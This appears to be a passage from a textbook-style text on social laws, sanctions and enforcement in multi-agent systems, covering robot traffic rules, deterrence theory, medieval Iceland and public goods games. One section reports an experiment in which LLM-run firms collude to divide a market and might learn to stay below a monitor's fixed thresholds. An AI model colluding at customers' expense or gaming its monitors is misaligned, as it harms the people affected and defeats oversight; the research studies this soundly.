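Several laws are often useful in the same setting. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, proposed two criteria for choosing among them. One is that a law should be minimal, meaning that lifting any of its restrictions would make it no longer useful.

Their example is a circular track of stations. At each step a robot can move forward, move back or stay still, and it can see the two stations on either side. If every robot must always move forward, none of them collide and each can reach every station. But this law forbids more than it needs to. A minimal law has only two rules:

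- A robot may not stay still if there is another robot at the station directly behind it.
- A robot may move back only if the two stations behind it are both free.

The first rule keeps a robot from blocking the one behind it, and the second stops two robots from entering the same gap from opposite sides. A robot with no other robot close behind can therefore pause or return to a station it has just passed.

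To use this freedom, however, a robot needs working sensors that can distinguish three situations: a robot directly behind it, a robot two stations behind it, and nobody at either station. A robot that must always move forward doesn't have to distinguish any of them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call one law simpler than another if it merges some of the situations that agents have to tell apart, and call a useful law simple if no useful law is simpler. They proved that no law for the circular track is both minimal and simple, but that a variant of Traffic Law 5 is both.

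Which criterion matters more depends on what the agents can reliably observe. On a country road, a driver who can see oncoming cars can safely follow a rule that permits overtaking when the other lane is clear. At night, with weak headlights, a complete ban on overtaking would be better. Minimal laws can also be hard to find, because deciding whether a law would remain useful if it permitted one more action is NP-hard.

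### Learned traffic rules for warehouses

Designers can have a computer try out many traffic laws and keep those that work, instead of working one out by hand. *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots that receive a new target each time they reach one. In the paper's most elaborate method, a neural network generates a traffic law that specifies which passages are one-way and what penalty the robots assign to each move when they choose a route. The researchers simulated traffic under each law, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the more successful networks, for 20,000 trials in all. Another algorithm reversed some one-way passages where necessary so that robots could still get from anywhere to anywhere.

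The table gives the average number of targets that all the robots together reached at each step.

| Traffic rules | Warehouse, 400 robots | Open floor, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 6.35 |
| One-way lanes designed by hand | 3.20 | 12.79 |
| Learned costs | 4.08 | 19.39 |
| Learned costs and one-way passages | 4.42 | 18.51 |

A one-way passage forbids a move, while a cost only discourages it, like the landlord's order and fee in the previous section. In the warehouse, where two robots that meet head-on have little room to pass each other, the robots did best with both one-way passages and costs. On the open floor, they did slightly better with costs alone.

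These results come from a planner that moves the robots step by step using fixed priority rules. Zhang and colleagues also tested a planner that searches for collision-free paths, with 220 robots in the same warehouse. All 50 runs ended in a jam without traffic rules, as did all 50 with the hand-designed lanes, but none did with the learned costs and one-way passages.

In both cases one program controlled all the robots, so the experiments do not show how well independently programmed robots would do under the same rules. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes a system even closer to central command. It uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring reward) to decide which robot's path the planner should work out first. The order changes with the traffic, so the robots have no fixed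 rule on which to base their own plans, as they would under a social law.

### Laws that agents have a reason to obey

All these designs assume that the agents obey, but rival firms may program their robots to break a law when doing so benefits them. Tennenholtz therefore asked, in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), which laws agents would follow in their own interest. He considered cautious agents, which judge each action by the worst result it could bring. For example, a firm that has promised a customer a delivery may care most about what its robot is certain to achieve.

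The designer first chooses a minimum payoff. A law is then useful if each agent has an allowed action that guarantees it at least that minimum, as long as the other agent obeys. For the law to be stable as well, no forbidden action may guarantee an agent more than its allowed actions do while the other agent obeys, and all of an agent's allowed actions must guarantee it the same amount.

A law against blocking the aisle, without a penalty, fails this test, because a robot gains by blocking while the other obeys.

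Leaving the agents some choice can make a law more stable. Suppose two rival robots can each use a north or a south aisle, both wide enough to share. Robot 2 can also cut across one of the aisles to jump the queue at the packing station. This works if robot 1 is in the other aisle, but otherwise they crash.

| | Robot 2 takes north | Robot 2 takes south | Robot 2 cuts across north | Robot 2 cuts across south |
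|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes north | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Robot 1 takes south | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | −2, −2 |

If the minimum payoff is 1, no law that fixes a single action for each robot is stable. Whether the law assigns robot 1 to the north aisle or the south, robot 2 knows that the other aisle is empty and gains by cutting across it.

But a law that forbids only cutting across and lets both robots use either aisle is stable. Robot 2 no longer knows where robot 1 will be, so cutting across could bring it −2, while using an aisle guarantees it 1. Tennenholtz proved the same point with a game in which each agent has four actions.

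This law's stability depends on robot 2's caution. If robot 2 instead maximises its average payoff and notices that robot 1 takes the north aisle more than three-quarters of the time, it gains by cutting across the south aisle.

Some encounters have no stable law. For example, an inspection robot might gain by being in the same aisle as another robot that gains by avoiding it.

| | Other robot takes north | Other robot takes south |
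|---|---|---|
| Inspector takes north | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Inspector takes south | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |

If the law assigns each robot an aisle, one of them always gains by switching. When they share an aisle, the robot avoiding inspection gains by leaving, and when they don't, the inspector gains by joining it. Giving the robots a choice doesn't help, because one option always guarantees a higher payoff than the other. For example, if both may choose, going south guarantees the inspector 2, while going north guarantees it only 1. Going south also guarantees the other robot more, but if both go south, that robot does better by moving north.

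Designers can also pay agents to accept restrictions. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes an auction in which each agent reports what it would cost to give up an action, and a program chooses which actions to forbid and how much to pay each agent. The payments make honest reporting each agent's best choice, and no agent expects to lose by taking part. Among all schemes with these two properties, the auction gives the designer the highest expected profit, meaning the value of the resulting system minus the payments.

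The auction assumes that an agent finds every restriction equally costly, which is unrealistic if some actions matter much more to it than others. It deals with agents that would lie about their costs, but it also treats a forbidden action as one the agent can no longer take, so it does not deal with agents that would accept the payment and then break the law.

### Rogue robots

Agents may also break a law because they are faulty or hostile. Southey, in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, simulated a slightly modified version of Traffic Law 2 on a 48-by-48 grid, with eight law-abiding robots and one rogue. Each test ran for 10 million steps. The simulation counted collisions but did not penalise them, and robots that collided carried on.

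| Behaviour of the rogue | Targets reached per law-abiding robot | Average collisions per robot | Targets reached by the rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rogue | 63,402 | 0 | – |
| Moves at random | 63,329 | 6,022 | – |
| Obeys, but stops working about half the time | 60,712 | 0 | 32,217 |
| Parks in a busy junction | 1 | 0 | – |
| Chases other robots to hit them | 63,292 | 12,063 | – |
| Takes the shortest path regardless of others | 63,300 | 2,004 | 318,122 |
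| Takes the shortest path but avoids collisions | 63,377 | 0 | 313,870 |

The robot parked in a junction did by far the most damage. Within 300 steps all the others were stuck behind it, because they could neither enter its square nor leave their lanes. A robot that broke down permanently there would presumably have had the same effect. Fernandez and colleagues describe an earlier measure, *k*-robustness, which concerns how many agents can break a law before the system stops working. The traffic law does badly on this measure, because one badly placed robot was enough to stop the system.

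The considerate rule-breaker in the last row shows a different weakness: a robot can gain by breaking the law while the others obey it. This robot took the shortest path to its targets but stayed off any square that another robot might enter next. It reached almost five times as many targets as the law-abiding robots and never collided with them, even in tests of a billion steps. It could avoid them because the law made their movements easy to predict.

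This gives robots a strong incentive to break the law. It also suggests that the law was too strict for such light traffic, with only nine robots on 2,304 squares. If every robot had broken the law in the same way, they would have been harder to predict, and the advantage of breaking it would probably have been smaller.

Southey proposes that a robot at a blocked junction be free to leave its lane once it has waited longer than the law could ever require. It would avoid other robots until it was past the obstacle, then rejoin its route. Rogue robots that keep moving are harder to handle. Southey suggests a central authority that warns the other robots about an offender or gets them to block its way, but acknowledges that such an authority can't always watch every robot's moves.

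## Written laws, obligations and penalties

Southey's rogue robots gained by breaking a traffic law that carried no penalty. A penalty gives agents a reason to obey a law, but the lawmaker first has to write the law precisely enough for agents to know when they have broken it and what penalty will follow.

### The parts of a written rule

Suppose that programs buy and sell goods for rival firms, and the sellers want buyers to pay on time. "Pay promptly" is too vague for a program to follow. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a more exact form, with a condition, a required or forbidden result, a deadline and a sanction. A payment rule for the trading programs could look like this:

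| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Every buyer in the market |
| Condition | The buyer has accepted a delivery and received an invoice |
| Type | Obligation |
| Required result | The seller has the money |
| Deadline | 7 days after the invoice |
| Sanction | No buying on credit for 30 days |
| What the buyer owes after a breach | The invoice plus 5 per cent within 15 days; failing that, the invoice plus 10 per cent within a month |
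| Exception | The buyer may withhold payment for goods it has reported as faulty |

The obligation begins when the condition is met and lasts until the buyer pays or the deadline passes. A buyer who reaches the deadline without paying has broken the obligation, whereas a prohibition is fulfilled when its deadline passes without the forbidden act. If the rule forbids a buyer to resell goods for 30 days, the buyer has obeyed after 30 days without reselling them.

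Late-payment surcharges are an example of a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only because the agent has broken another obligation. A buyer with an invoice for 1,000 must pay it by day 7. If the buyer misses that deadline, it owes 1,050 by day 15, and if it misses that one too, it owes 1,100 by the end of the month. Without the later obligations, a buyer that missed the first deadline would have no rule to follow from day 8. A sanction is different because other agents carry it out. The market can cut off a buyer's credit without the buyer's cooperation, but the seller gets the 1,050 only if the buyer pays, and the buyer may default again.

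The exception is a permission that lifts the obligation in certain cases. A buyer cannot violate it, because nothing requires the buyer to use it.

Even an exact rule, such as a deadline for paying an invoice, needs support from other rules. Lawmakers have to define what counts as payment, for instance a completed bank transfer but not a promise to pay. Rules can also conflict, as when a driver must load cargo where parking is forbidden, so lawmakers have to decide which rule takes priority. Enforcers also need records. If two buyers each have an unpaid invoice, an enforcer needs the dates to tell which of them is late.

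### Types of sanction

Cutting off credit is one possible reaction to a late payment. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues sort sanctions along six dimensions in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016). Their example is three neighbours, John, Joseph and Mary, who sell solar power to a broker. The broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours between them in a month, and $0.02 otherwise. If each supplies 350, they earn $52.50 in total. If Mary's panel produces nothing because she neglected its maintenance, the other two earn $14 between them.

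| Dimension | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punish, reward, incapacitate, guide or enable | The neighbours advise Mary to have her panel serviced (guidance) |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | A regulator fines a power company; a customer criticises it |
| Locus | Directed at oneself or at others | Mary blames herself; John asks her for compensation |
| Mode | Direct or indirect | Mary pays compensation; John warns other people about her |
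| Polarity | Positive or negative | Joseph gets thanks for organising the group; Mary gets blame |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | The regulator imposes a fine; John quietly trusts Mary less |

Incapacitation, one purpose of sanctions, takes away an agent's ability to offend, as when the regulator bans a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. It resembles a hard constraint, but it is temporary and follows a violation. Enablement, another purpose, gives an agent more scope to behave well, for example by letting a reliable broker trade round the clock instead of for eight hours a day.

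The choice of sanction depends on why the agent broke the rule. A fine gives Mary a reason to look after her panel, but if she doesn't know how, advice will help more. A sanction she doesn't notice protects John from relying on her again, but it can hardly teach her anything.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker formulated the modern theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the risk of punishment.

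As with the penalty for blocking an aisle, let *p* be the probability of punishment and *s* the size of the penalty, and let *g* be the gain from a violation. A violator gets *g* if it escapes and *g* − *s* if it doesn't, so its average result is

(1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − *s*) = *g* − *ps*

An agent that obeys gets 0, so it does better to obey when *ps* is greater than *g*. This assumes that the agent cares only about its average result and keeps its gain even when caught.

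Suppose a buyer gains 20 by paying an invoice late. The table shows the penalty at which late payment breaks even, and any larger penalty deters it.

| Probability of punishment | Break-even penalty | Chance of escaping punishment ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0% |
| 50% | 40 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 200 | 35% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 90% |

In the formula, a penalty of 2,000 with a 1 per cent chance of punishment is equivalent to a certain penalty of 20. The larger penalty also seems cheaper to enforce, because the market can check one invoice in a hundred instead of all of them. In practice, severity is a poor substitute for certainty for several reasons.

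One limit on fines is that the offender may be unable to pay. If a buyer has only 500 in its account, the market can collect at most 500, so it has to catch at least 4 per cent of late payments.

Many agents also learn about penalties from experience. If the risk of punishment is 1 per cent, nine out of ten buyers could pay late ten times without being punished, and a program that learns by trial and error would come to treat paying late as profitable. Delayed punishment has a similar effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, summarise psychological research that found punishment most effective when it is certain and follows the act immediately.

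If the market also wrongly punishes a fraction *q* of punctual payments, punctual buyers lose an average of *qs* per payment, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*s* > *g*. With *p* at 50 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent, a penalty of 41 is still enough. But if *p* is also 1 per cent, no penalty, however large, deters late payment, because punctual buyers run the same risk of punishment as late ones.

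A very large penalty for a small offence can also encourage worse ones. A buyer that already owes 2,000 for being a day late has little reason to pay the invoice at all, unless the penalty for never paying is larger. The people who impose penalties may also refuse to apply one that harsh. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured deterrence when they made laws but mostly matched the punishment to the harm when they sentenced an offender.

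The gain is also fixed in the formula, but in practice it can depend on what other agents do. Gneezy and Rustichini note that when a penalty drives some criminals out of business, crime can become more profitable for those who remain.

### Prices and sanctions

In Becker's formula, a penalty is just another cost. The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that this misses the distinction between a price, which is paid for doing something permitted, and a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. The two affect behaviour differently even when both are monetary.

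When a landlord charges a robot by the minute for blocking an aisle while it loads, each change in the price changes the robot's behaviour a little. Suppose the first minute of blocking is worth 10 to the robot's owner, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. If the landlord charges 4.5 a minute, the robot blocks the aisle for six minutes, since the seventh is worth only 4. If the charge rises to 5.5, it leaves after five.

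Now suppose that the landlord forbids blocking for more than three minutes and always catches offenders. Staying for all ten minutes would bring the robot another 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. A penalty of 30 or 50 makes it leave after three minutes. As long as the penalty is large enough, the time limit determines when the robot leaves. But if the penalty is only 20, the robot stays for all ten minutes and pays the 20 as a flat price for staying as long as it likes.

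Cooter concluded that the choice between a charge and a penalty should depend on what the authority knows. If it can measure the harm done by each minute a robot stays, it can charge that amount and let the robots decide how long to stay. If it knows how long robots should be allowed to stay, but not how much harm a longer stay does, it should set a limit and a penalty well above what any robot could gain by exceeding it.

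A well-known field study shows what can happen when a penalty is too small. Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four were the control group. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

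| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. Uncertain punishment can't explain this, because the teachers always knew who was late. The fine was small, though, compared with a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, or a parking fine, which was 75.

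The fine was low, which explains why it deterred few parents, but not why more of them came late than when lateness was free. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe the best-known explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into a commodity. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher could now feel they were paying for a service.

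Gneezy and Rustichini also propose an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The contract specified no consequence for lateness, so parents had to guess. Some may have feared that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often. A parent who saw a 5 per cent risk of a loss worth 1,000 shekels faced an expected penalty of 50 shekels. When the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents learned that it was probably lenient and would do nothing worse. They still knew this after the fine ended, which fits the results for the last four weeks. The explanation also fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks of the fine, as parents tested how the centres would react.

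The study was small, and it does not show that fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. Lateness fell when a French city began to fine late parents at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the centres could exclude a child as a last resort. These parents had less reason to think they were buying extra time or that a fine was the worst that could happen.

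### Law without a central enforcer

The day-care centres could add fines to the monthly bill, but in other settings nobody has the power to collect a fine. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast return to the argument from their 2012 model that law can work without a central enforcer if a public institution tells people which acts to punish.

In the model, a seller supplies two buyers, A and B. Suppose each pays 10 in advance in every period, and a proper delivery costs the seller 6, leaving a profit of 4. Now and then the seller can save the 6 by sending one buyer worthless goods. The buyers cannot get their money back, but they can refuse to buy in the next period. The seller values next period's profits at 90 per cent of this period's.

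If the seller cheats A and only A boycotts, the seller loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the gain from cheating. If B also boycotts, the loss is 7.2 and cheating becomes unprofitable. In general, with price *P*, cost *c* and a discount factor δ (delta, here 0.9), a joint boycott deters the seller when 2δ(*P* − *c*) exceeds *c*.

B has not been cheated and does not care about A, so B needs another reason to join the boycott. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to each buyer and an undeterred seller cheats each buyer in one period out of five. B then gains 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 per period on average, so B would rather buy from a dishonest seller than not buy. With an honest seller, B would gain 5 per period. A boycott therefore costs B 2 once, but if it keeps the seller honest, B gains an extra 3 in every later period, which is worth 27 today.

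B's boycott has this effect because, if B kept buying after A was cheated, A and the seller would conclude that B no longer finds the arrangement worthwhile. A won't boycott alone, so the seller could cheat both of them from then on.

The buyers have so far agreed on what cheating is, but Hadfield and Weingast assume that buyers often disagree. A delivery three days late can stop production at a factory that keeps no stock but do no harm to a firm with a full storeroom. If each buyer boycotted whenever it felt cheated, the other would not know when to join in, and the seller would not know what to avoid. The buyers need a shared, public classification of acts as punishable or not punishable. A court, a merchants' guild or a group of village elders can provide one without any power to enforce it.

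B can gain from joining a boycott even if the classification only partly matches B's own view. If it covers a share *r* of the deliveries that B considers wrongful, the boycott is worth 27*r* to B and costs 2, so B gains if *r* is above about 7 per cent. But if the goods are worth 20 and the seller would cheat B in only one period out of 25, a boycott costs B 9.2 and brings at most 7.2, so B won't join even if the classification matches B's view exactly.

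This gives a practical reason for some features people associate with the rule of law. The classification must be public so that everyone can predict it, and general enough to cover wrongs against both buyers. It must be stable, because B boycotts today for the sake of protection later. It must also be open to new arguments, so that a buyer with unusual needs can hope to have them recognised.

The model proves that such an order can sustain itself, but not that one will arise. It also assumes that both buyers see every delivery and that it takes both of them to deter the seller. In a market with a thousand buyers, the boycott would work just as well without B, so B would be tempted to keep buying.

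Medieval Iceland had courts but no state to enforce their judgments. Kerekes and Williamson's *Discovering Law* describes an elaborate legal system that worked from 930 to 1262 without a central government. Icelanders brought their own cases to court, and the usual penalty was a payment to the victim, even for murder. According to the blog Isegoria, a court could outlaw an offender who refused to pay, which made it legal to kill him and take his property. *Mightier Than Kings*, an article by the libertarian group The Advocates, adds that a lesser form of outlawry required the offender to leave the island for three years.

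Iceland had a central assembly, the Althing, where an official called the lawspeaker recited the laws from memory. Iceland therefore classified conduct as lawful or unlawful centrally and publicly, but left enforcement to the victim's family and allies. A verdict of outlawry made it clear to everyone that the offender had lost the protection of the law.

Iceland's legal system lasted for more than three centuries, which is strong evidence that law can survive without police, but weaker evidence that such law protects everyone. A victim with few allies could win a case and still be unable to enforce the verdict. By the thirteenth century, a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies and fought one another, and the Icelanders eventually accepted the rule of the Norwegian king.

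### Penalties in a market of LLM firms

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written law works on LLM agents without any enforcement. The experiment used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two LLM firms made the same two products, and each firm could make one product at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and had instructions to maximise their long-run profit.

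If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises from about 63 to 70, and each earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 more per round, at the customers' expense.

The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them. Nothing happened to firms that broke the ban. In the third, the researchers published rules with penalties, and two programs that did not use a language model enforced them.

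One program, the oracle, detects possible violations. It checks the public market data for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product, one firm dominating the sales of a product, or both changing their output in the same direction at once. When these measures cross fixed thresholds, it opens a case. The other program, the controller, decides what happens next, and can take only the steps that the published rules contain:

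1. A firm first gets a warning, which costs it nothing.
2. If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35 per cent of its profit for the round. The rate rises to 75 and then 100 per cent for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
3. As a last resort, the controller suspends the firm, which then cannot produce anything for several rounds.

Warnings expire, and a firm that goes two rounds in a row without a violation earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level. Before every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and the steps it can take to recover.

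The deterrence formula indicates how strong these penalties are. For a firm that earns 1,800 by dividing the market, the first fine is 630, which outweighs the gain of 356 if the firm expects to be fined in more than 57 per cent of rounds. This threshold falls to 26 per cent at the 75 per cent rate and to 20 per cent at the full rate.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Published rules with penalties |
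|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had no reliable effect. Firms run by the model Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it, but firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The rules with penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested.

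It is less clear how much of this the penalties themselves caused. The notices also included advice to make both products and avoid dividing the market, repeated every round along with the firm's current status. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the fines. The oracle also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to stay below its thresholds without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

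The controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms seem to have changed their behaviour partly because they experienced the penalties, not only because they were threatened with them.

The experiment also shows how enforcement can change a rule. The main written rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently, but the oracle cannot observe how a firm reaches its decision. It instead enforces a ban on certain patterns in the market, which two firms could produce without coordinating.

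Each firm still chose its own output, so this was not central command. But a single system, designed by the researchers, detected every violation and applied every penalty. The result is good evidence that enforced law works better than unenforced law, but we can't tell from it whether the firms could have policed one another.

### Agents that write their own laws

The firms in the Cournot market could not change their rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system needs secondary rules, which govern how people make and change the primary rules of conduct. Without them, when circumstances change, a community has to wait for its customs to adapt slowly.

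The fishing communities in Rehm's September 2026 study had a secondary rule of this kind, which let a majority of the agents pass new laws. Each proposed law was written as a short program, and the system first tested it on a copy of the lake and the agents' accounts. If the proposal failed, for example because it created money from nothing, the agent that proposed it received an error message and could revise it twice. The voters then saw a summary and a preview of the law's effects. Once passed, a law ran automatically in every round, so the agents did not have to detect violations or pay anyone to punish violators.

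The voting record helps explain why these laws did so little once the lake could no longer feed everyone. Across the main experiments, the agents made 2,171 proposals and passed 531.

| Type of proposal | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for poorer members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
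| Expulsion, with nobody removed in the preview | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The last type of law would expel someone only if a certain condition arose later. To test whether this form caused the difference in votes, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put several versions of it to agents. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the expulsion took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the same expulsion was postponed until a future crisis. The gap remained when voters could read the full program, and most of them described the expulsion correctly in their own words, so they had not overlooked it.

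Self-interest also affected the votes. In seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal when the preview showed that it would expel them rather than someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would expel another agent, and 3 per cent when they would expel Qwen itself.

These results suggest that a community should agree on painful rules before anyone knows whom they will hurt. But agents may approve a harsh law too easily when its victims are unknown, and their votes were easy to sway. In a separate test under severe scarcity, the share of agents that accepted their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on a single sentence added to their instructions.

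## Punishment by other agents and who pays for it

In the market of LLM firms, a program applied the penalties. Without such a program, agents have to punish violators themselves, and the punisher usually has to give something up. Economists use the public goods game to study who will make that sacrifice. In this experiment, each player gains by keeping their money, but all gain more if everyone contributes.

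### Three contributors and a free rider

Suppose four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. The table shows what players end up with if each contributes everything or nothing.

| Number of contributors | Each contributor has | Each free rider has |
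|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player gains 12 tokens by keeping its 20, whatever the others do. If all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 20 instead of 32.

Now the players can see one another's contributions and punish each other. Each token a player spends on punishment takes three from its target. If three contributors each spend two tokens punishing one free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends up with 26, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. Each punisher ends up with 22. If the free rider contributes from the next round on, each punisher earns 8 more per round, which more than makes up for the two tokens it spent.

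But a contributor who leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefit without spending any tokens, which is called second-order free riding. If two of the three spend three tokens each, the free rider still loses 18, and the third contributor keeps 24. If all three contributors wait for someone else to punish, nobody does, and the free rider again profits by keeping the 20 tokens. The two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model avoided this problem only because a boycott needed both of them.

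### Punishment in human experiments

People punish much more than this reasoning suggests. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students in Zurich play the game with these payoffs, for six rounds with punishment and six without. The groups changed every round so that no two students met twice. A free rider might contribute more after being punished, but the punisher would not be in the later groups that benefited.

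Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once. About three-quarters of the punishments came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, 78 per cent of the students contributed at least 15 tokens, while in the last round without it, 76 per cent contributed 5 or fewer. Students said that free riders would make them angry, and Fehr and Gächter think anger probably motivated the punishment.

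Higher contributions do not always make a group richer, because each token spent on punishment takes three more from the member punished, for a total loss of four. Full contribution gains a group of four 48 tokens a round, so spending 12 tokens on punishment would cancel the gain. Gächter, Renner and Sonnemans (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, found that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it when the game lasted 50 rounds, but not when it lasted 10. In the longer game, the threat of punishment alone was usually enough to keep contributions high after the first rounds.

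Punishers also don't always target free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Part of this antisocial punishment was probably revenge by free riders on people they suspected of punishing them. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

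Antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. Suppose free riders lose an average of 18 tokens to punishment and contributors lose 9. A player who stops contributing then loses 9 more tokens to punishment but gains 12, ending up 3 tokens better off on average.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One remedy for second-order free riding is a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested the idea in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), using a simulation with 20 players. Each player has a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. Axelrod began with a game that had no metanorm:

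1. Each player gets four chances to cheat. Each chance comes with a randomly drawn probability that any other given player will see the offence. The player cheats if its boldness exceeds this probability, which gains it 3 points and costs every other player 1.
2. A player who sees the offence punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishment costs the cheat 9 points and the punisher 2.
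3. The players then produce the next generation. Those who score at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those at least one below have none, and the rest have one. Offspring inherit their parent's levels, with occasional random changes.

If the probability of being seen is 0.2 and vengefulness averages 0.5, then on average 3.8 of the 19 other players see an offence and 1.9 punish it. The cheat gains 3 points from the offence and loses 17.1 from the punishment. But every punisher also loses 2 points, while a player who never punishes avoids that loss. Vengefulness therefore tends to fall over the generations, and boldness then rises.

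Axelrod then added the metanorm, which let players also punish anyone who saw an offence and let it pass. The target again lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. With the same numbers, a player who lets an offence pass faces 18 possible punishers and loses 9 × 18 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 16.2 points on average, whereas it would have lost 2 by punishing the cheat. In all five runs, vengefulness rose and cheating nearly disappeared.

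The metanorm needs a minimum of vengefulness to get started. In this example, the expected loss from letting an offence pass falls below 2 when average vengefulness is under about 6 per cent. Axelrod also avoided the question of who punishes a player that fails to enforce the metanorm. He used a single level of vengefulness for punishing cheats and for punishing bystanders who let them off, so players willing to do one were automatically willing to do the other. Real agents might do only one.

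An established norm can also collapse. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied how this happens in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* by running Axelrod's model for much longer. When nobody cheats, vengefulness neither harms nor helps an agent, so random changes can gradually remove it. A bold newcomer can then cheat with little risk.

Mahmoud and colleagues also object that Axelrod's players can copy strategies that ought to be private and are aware of every violation and punishment. In the revised model, agents learn from experience instead of copying, and they can punish a bystander only if they saw the original offence. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the risk of collapse helps explain why societies accept a central authority that enforces laws.

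### Paying for punishment in advance

A group can also collect the money for punishment before anyone has broken a rule. Suppose each player pays two tokens into a fund at the start of every round. If three players pay, the fund holds six tokens, enough to take 18 from a free rider, as before. The advantage is that everyone can see who has not paid, even in a round when all four contribute to the pot. With peer punishment, a player who would never punish looks just like the others until somebody free-rides.

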